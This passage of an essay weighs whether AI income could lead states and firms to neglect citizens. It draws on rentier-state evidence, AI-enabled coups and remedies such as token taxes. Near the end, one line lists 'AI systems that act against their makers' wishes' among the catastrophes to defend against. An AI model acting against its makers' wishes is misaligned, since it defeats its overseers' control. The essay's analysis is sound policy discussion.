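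The two studies can both be right. A graduate who wanted to write software but takes a hotel job is not unemployed, but exposed occupations have one fewer young worker. The household survey is also too small to measure narrow groups precisely, so it could miss a moderate effect.

The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found in October that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

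## Would states and firms that live on AI income stop investing in people?

Oil income probably weakens a government's economic reason to invest in its people. Some oil states have built good schools and hospitals anyway, because their rulers answered to voters or feared a revolt. AI income is therefore most dangerous if people lose their political power along with their wages.

### From wages to AI income

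In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in April 2025, Drago and Laine argue that large organizations take care of people now because people bring in taxes or profits and can remove leaders from power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on taxes gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A technology company that depends on scarce engineers pays them well, feeds them and does their laundry.

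If AI did the same work as people better and more cheaply, states and firms would lose their financial reason to invest in people. Companies would profit from AI rather than from employees, and governments would tax those companies rather than people's wages. Money spent on educating someone would no longer come back as taxes or profits. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that parents will still want human teachers, but ask who would have a reason to fund the schools.

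Some writers who compare AI to oil expect AI income to weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil income does. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries, its army and the rest of its economy, whereas AI and robots could eventually do all of that. Oil's owners also have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, a reason that AI's owners lack.

The series builds on an earlier essay in which Laine argued that AI would make capital more powerful and labor less so. Two papers had made similar arguments in January 2025. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) wrote that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. They added that states also depend on people as soldiers, police and officials. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argued that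 elites would gain an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, but presented this as an unlikely extreme.

The wage models imply fairly directly that companies would stop investing in people, since a firm has no business reason to train workers it doesn't need. Governments are harder to predict because they don't exist to make a profit. The best available evidence of how they would behave comes from rentier states. The chapter that defines the intelligence curse bases its argument on these states and doesn't mention Dutch disease.

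### A warning sign in government revenue

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil. Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse will have begun when other countries start getting similar shares of their revenue from AI companies.

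Their own figures show the limits of this test. The revenue share can indicate that a government has less need for its people's work, but not how it will treat them. Norway and Congo depend on resources to almost the same degree, yet Norway has the world's second-highest score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. In Congo, nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

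States might also never collect much AI income. Irwin, Wu and Barez warn in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that AI companies can move their profits to low-tax countries, as other multinationals do. A government that lost its income from wage taxes and couldn't tax AI profits would have little to invest in people, whatever its incentives.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource rents of slightly above $8,000 per person from 1995 to 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Most people there stayed very poor while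 the president's small circle controlled the oil money.

Eibl and Hertog assume, much as Drago and Laine do, that a ruler funded by oil gains less economically from schools and clinics than one funded by taxes, and that educated citizens may be harder to control. They therefore expect oil-funded rulers, by default, to enrich themselves and neglect everyone else. But these rulers start spending on welfare when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government, as one did in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. Oil money lets them pay for welfare and security forces at the same time.

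To test this beyond Oman, they compared countries facing such a threat with weighted combinations of countries that had followed similar trends but faced none. Over the 15 years after the threat appeared, secondary school enrollment in oil-rich states averaged 15 percentage points higher than in their comparison groups. Oil-poor states showed no such gain, and neither did oil-rich states facing separatists, who want self-rule and are hard to win over with better public services. The estimate depends on only nine oil-rich countries, though a second statistical method gave broadly similar results.

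Drago and Laine cite this study but doubt that Oman's path will stay open. They argue that a ruler who gave in to threats could return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would let a government detect and defeat almost any revolt. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic about the risk of a return to repression. They write that welfare programs tend to last because cutting them gives the opposition something to rally around. But this protects the programs only if the ruler fears the opposition, and effective AI surveillance could weaken that fear.

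### Oil and democracy

When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had a capable, fairly honest bureaucracy. It has since built a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit good governance for this success and warn that few countries could copy it.

However, Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that governance explains their different outcomes. Causation could also run the other way. According to NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte argue that conflict and weak institutions make countries dependent on resources. For example, if war destroys a country's factories, mining will make up a larger share of its remaining economy.

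A more informative test compares each country with itself as its resource income changes. Haber and Menaldo (2011) ran this test in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for oil and minerals to hold back democracy. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that many versions of their analysis even suggested a "resource blessing".

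Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that from 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The difference is fivefold if the threshold for counting as a producer is more than $500 of oil income per person instead of $100.

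Their explanation is that a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms. This fits the theory of the rentier state, in which oil money matters because the government gets it. Looking at the later decades separately also makes sense because hardly any country produced much oil before the 1940s, so most of the two centuries of data reveal little about oil's effects.

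The timing suggests that large AI rents might have little effect on a country's politics while private companies keep them, and more once the government takes a big share. This is only partly reassuring, because AI companies could use their own wealth to influence governments.

Andersen and Ross's result is also about autocracies that stayed autocratic, not democracies that collapsed. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already strongly democratic did not. If AI income has the same effect, people in autocracies have more to fear from it than people in established democracies.

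### Oil and schools

The most direct test of the intelligence curse is whether governments with resource income spend less on education. Gylfason's *Natural resources, education, and economic development* (2001) found that countries with more of their wealth in natural resources spent less of their national income on education, had lower secondary school enrollment, and had fewer expected years of schooling for girls. Cockx and Francken (2015) found that resource-dependent countries had lower public education spending relative to GDP between 1995 and 2009, after adjusting for income, foreign aid and the age of the population.

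These studies may exaggerate the harm, because oil raises GDP. Suppose a country with a GDP of 100 spends 5 on schools, and then oil doubles its GDP and it spends 8. Education's share has fallen from 5% to 4%, although the schools have 60% more money. Eibl and Hertog point out that adjusting for income creates a similar problem, because it compares a country that recently got rich from oil with countries that got rich in other ways and usually have better schools. A few studies that avoid this adjustment find that natural resources improve health and education.

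Political differences probably also matter. Endrikat (2017) found that autocracies dependent on resources spent less on education, with slight evidence that they spent more on social protection, such as pensions and benefits, but they didn't spend relatively more on the military. That is roughly what a government would do if it wanted people to be content but had little use for their skills. Within China, where every province has the same national government, *How does natural resource dependence affect public education spending?* found that provinces more dependent on resources spent more on education, the opposite of a resource curse.

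Local studies of mining are also more favorable than the older comparisons between countries. Menon and van der Meulen Rodgers describe research finding that gold mines reduced child mortality and that rising copper production in Zambia increased household spending nearby. In India, women had better access to health care if they lived near mines that employed relatively many women. A law requiring mining companies to reinvest some of their profits locally was an important reason for the gains. AI that replaced workers would provide few such jobs, so communities would have to rely more on laws that share the profits.

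Taken together, the evidence supports a conditional curse. Resource income makes neglect affordable, and autocrats who feel safe often choose it.

### Votes, soldiers and coups

Retired people earn no wages, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. Voters whose work AI had replaced could demand the same treatment.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice and to draft and carry out laws, until voters could no longer understand or challenge what their government did. The state would also lose less by reducing citizens' rights if it didn't need their taxes or cooperation.

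Drago and Laine add that governments compete, so one that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fall behind another that let its companies reinvest everything. *The Intelligence Curse* describes a historical parallel in which scarce bronze weapons gave power to small elites who fought from chariots. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary people, and economic inequality fell. Great abundance might soften the competition between governments by making it cheap to support everyone, but Drago and Laine doubt that abundance would end it, since countries remain rivals however rich they get.

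Pensioners are an imperfect precedent, because working people pay for their pensions and expect to draw pensions themselves later. Norway is also an imperfect precedent, because its state gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil and still needs its citizens to work. No democracy has yet shown how it would treat a population whose work had little value.

A sudden seizure of power could matter more than any of these slow changes in incentives. Someone who controlled enough AI might stage a coup, or win power through propaganda and lobbying, long before governments stopped funding schools. Drago and Laine treat a coup as one form the curse could take, and the two dangers have a common cause, since AI can replace soldiers as well as workers. A coup today needs soldiers who will obey, and Kulveit and colleagues count soldiers' ability to refuse orders as an important check on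 governments. Automated forces would remove that check. But a country could share its AI income generously and still be vulnerable to a coup, so it would also need safeguards over who commands military AI.

### Remedies

One proposal is for the public to own or tax enough of the AI industry to pay everyone a share. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become before the United States could fund payments worth 11% of GDP. If the government captured about 15% of the income from AI, AI would have to be roughly 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation at the tasks it can take over, compared with 3.2 times if the government captured a third. In Nayebi's formula, doubling the government's share cuts the required productivity by a little over a third, so going from a one-third share to full nationalization lowers it by less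 than going from 15% to one-third.

Governments can capture AI income through ownership as well as taxes, as Singapore and Abu Dhabi do with their public investment funds. Angeloni, who warned of a new Dutch disease, doubts that a sovereign wealth fund can capture privately held AI gains. Norway claimed its share of the oil early, but private investors already own most of the AI industry. A government would have to buy its stake, probably at a price that reflects the profits investors expect.

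Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use instead. Customers often pay for language models by the token, a small unit of text that the models process. A 10% token tax would raise 10 cents on $1 of use. Each country would tax the AI used within its borders, so countries without their own AI companies would get revenue too. Cloud providers would check the token counts, but it isn't clear how a government would tax companies that run models on their own computers.

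The proposal exempts AI that businesses use as an input, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore owe nothing on the AI's work, and the tax would do little to slow the replacement of workers.

Both remedies raise money without restoring the incentive to invest in people. They would also increase the share of government revenue that comes from AI, which Drago and Laine treat as a warning sign. Norway's oil fund benefits its citizens because they control the government that runs it, and citizens under an autocrat would lack that protection. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens. But they overstate the evidence from oil when they write that most citizens of Oman and other oil states live in abject poverty.

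Diversification, the traditional advice to oil states, gives a government a reason to value its people's work. Saudi Arabia is trying it partly because demand for oil may decline. Diversification would be harder for a state that lives on AI income, because AI could do the work in the new industries too. Waiting may also be risky. *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps* (2026) presents a mathematical model of communities that depend on extractive industries. In the model, communities that start with enough skills and social ties can sustain a varied economy, but a shock such as falling commodity prices can push them abruptly and irreversibly into the resource curse.

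Drago and Laine want to change which technologies people build, because they expect better institutions alone to give way under economic pressure. Their program has three parts:

- Avert catastrophes, through defenses against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. This would weaken the case for putting AI under the control of a few people.
- Diffuse AI widely, first as tools that make people more productive and later as systems that answer to individual users.
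- Democratize institutions, so that they stay tied to people's needs.

The second part is the most distinctive and the hardest to sustain. Governments and companies will keep investing in people if tools keep people useful. But Drago and Laine also predict that competition will force companies to replace staff once AI works better alone, and the same competition would displace tools designed to keep people involved. Systems controlled by individual users might still earn money for their owners even then, if ordinary people could afford the computing power to run them.
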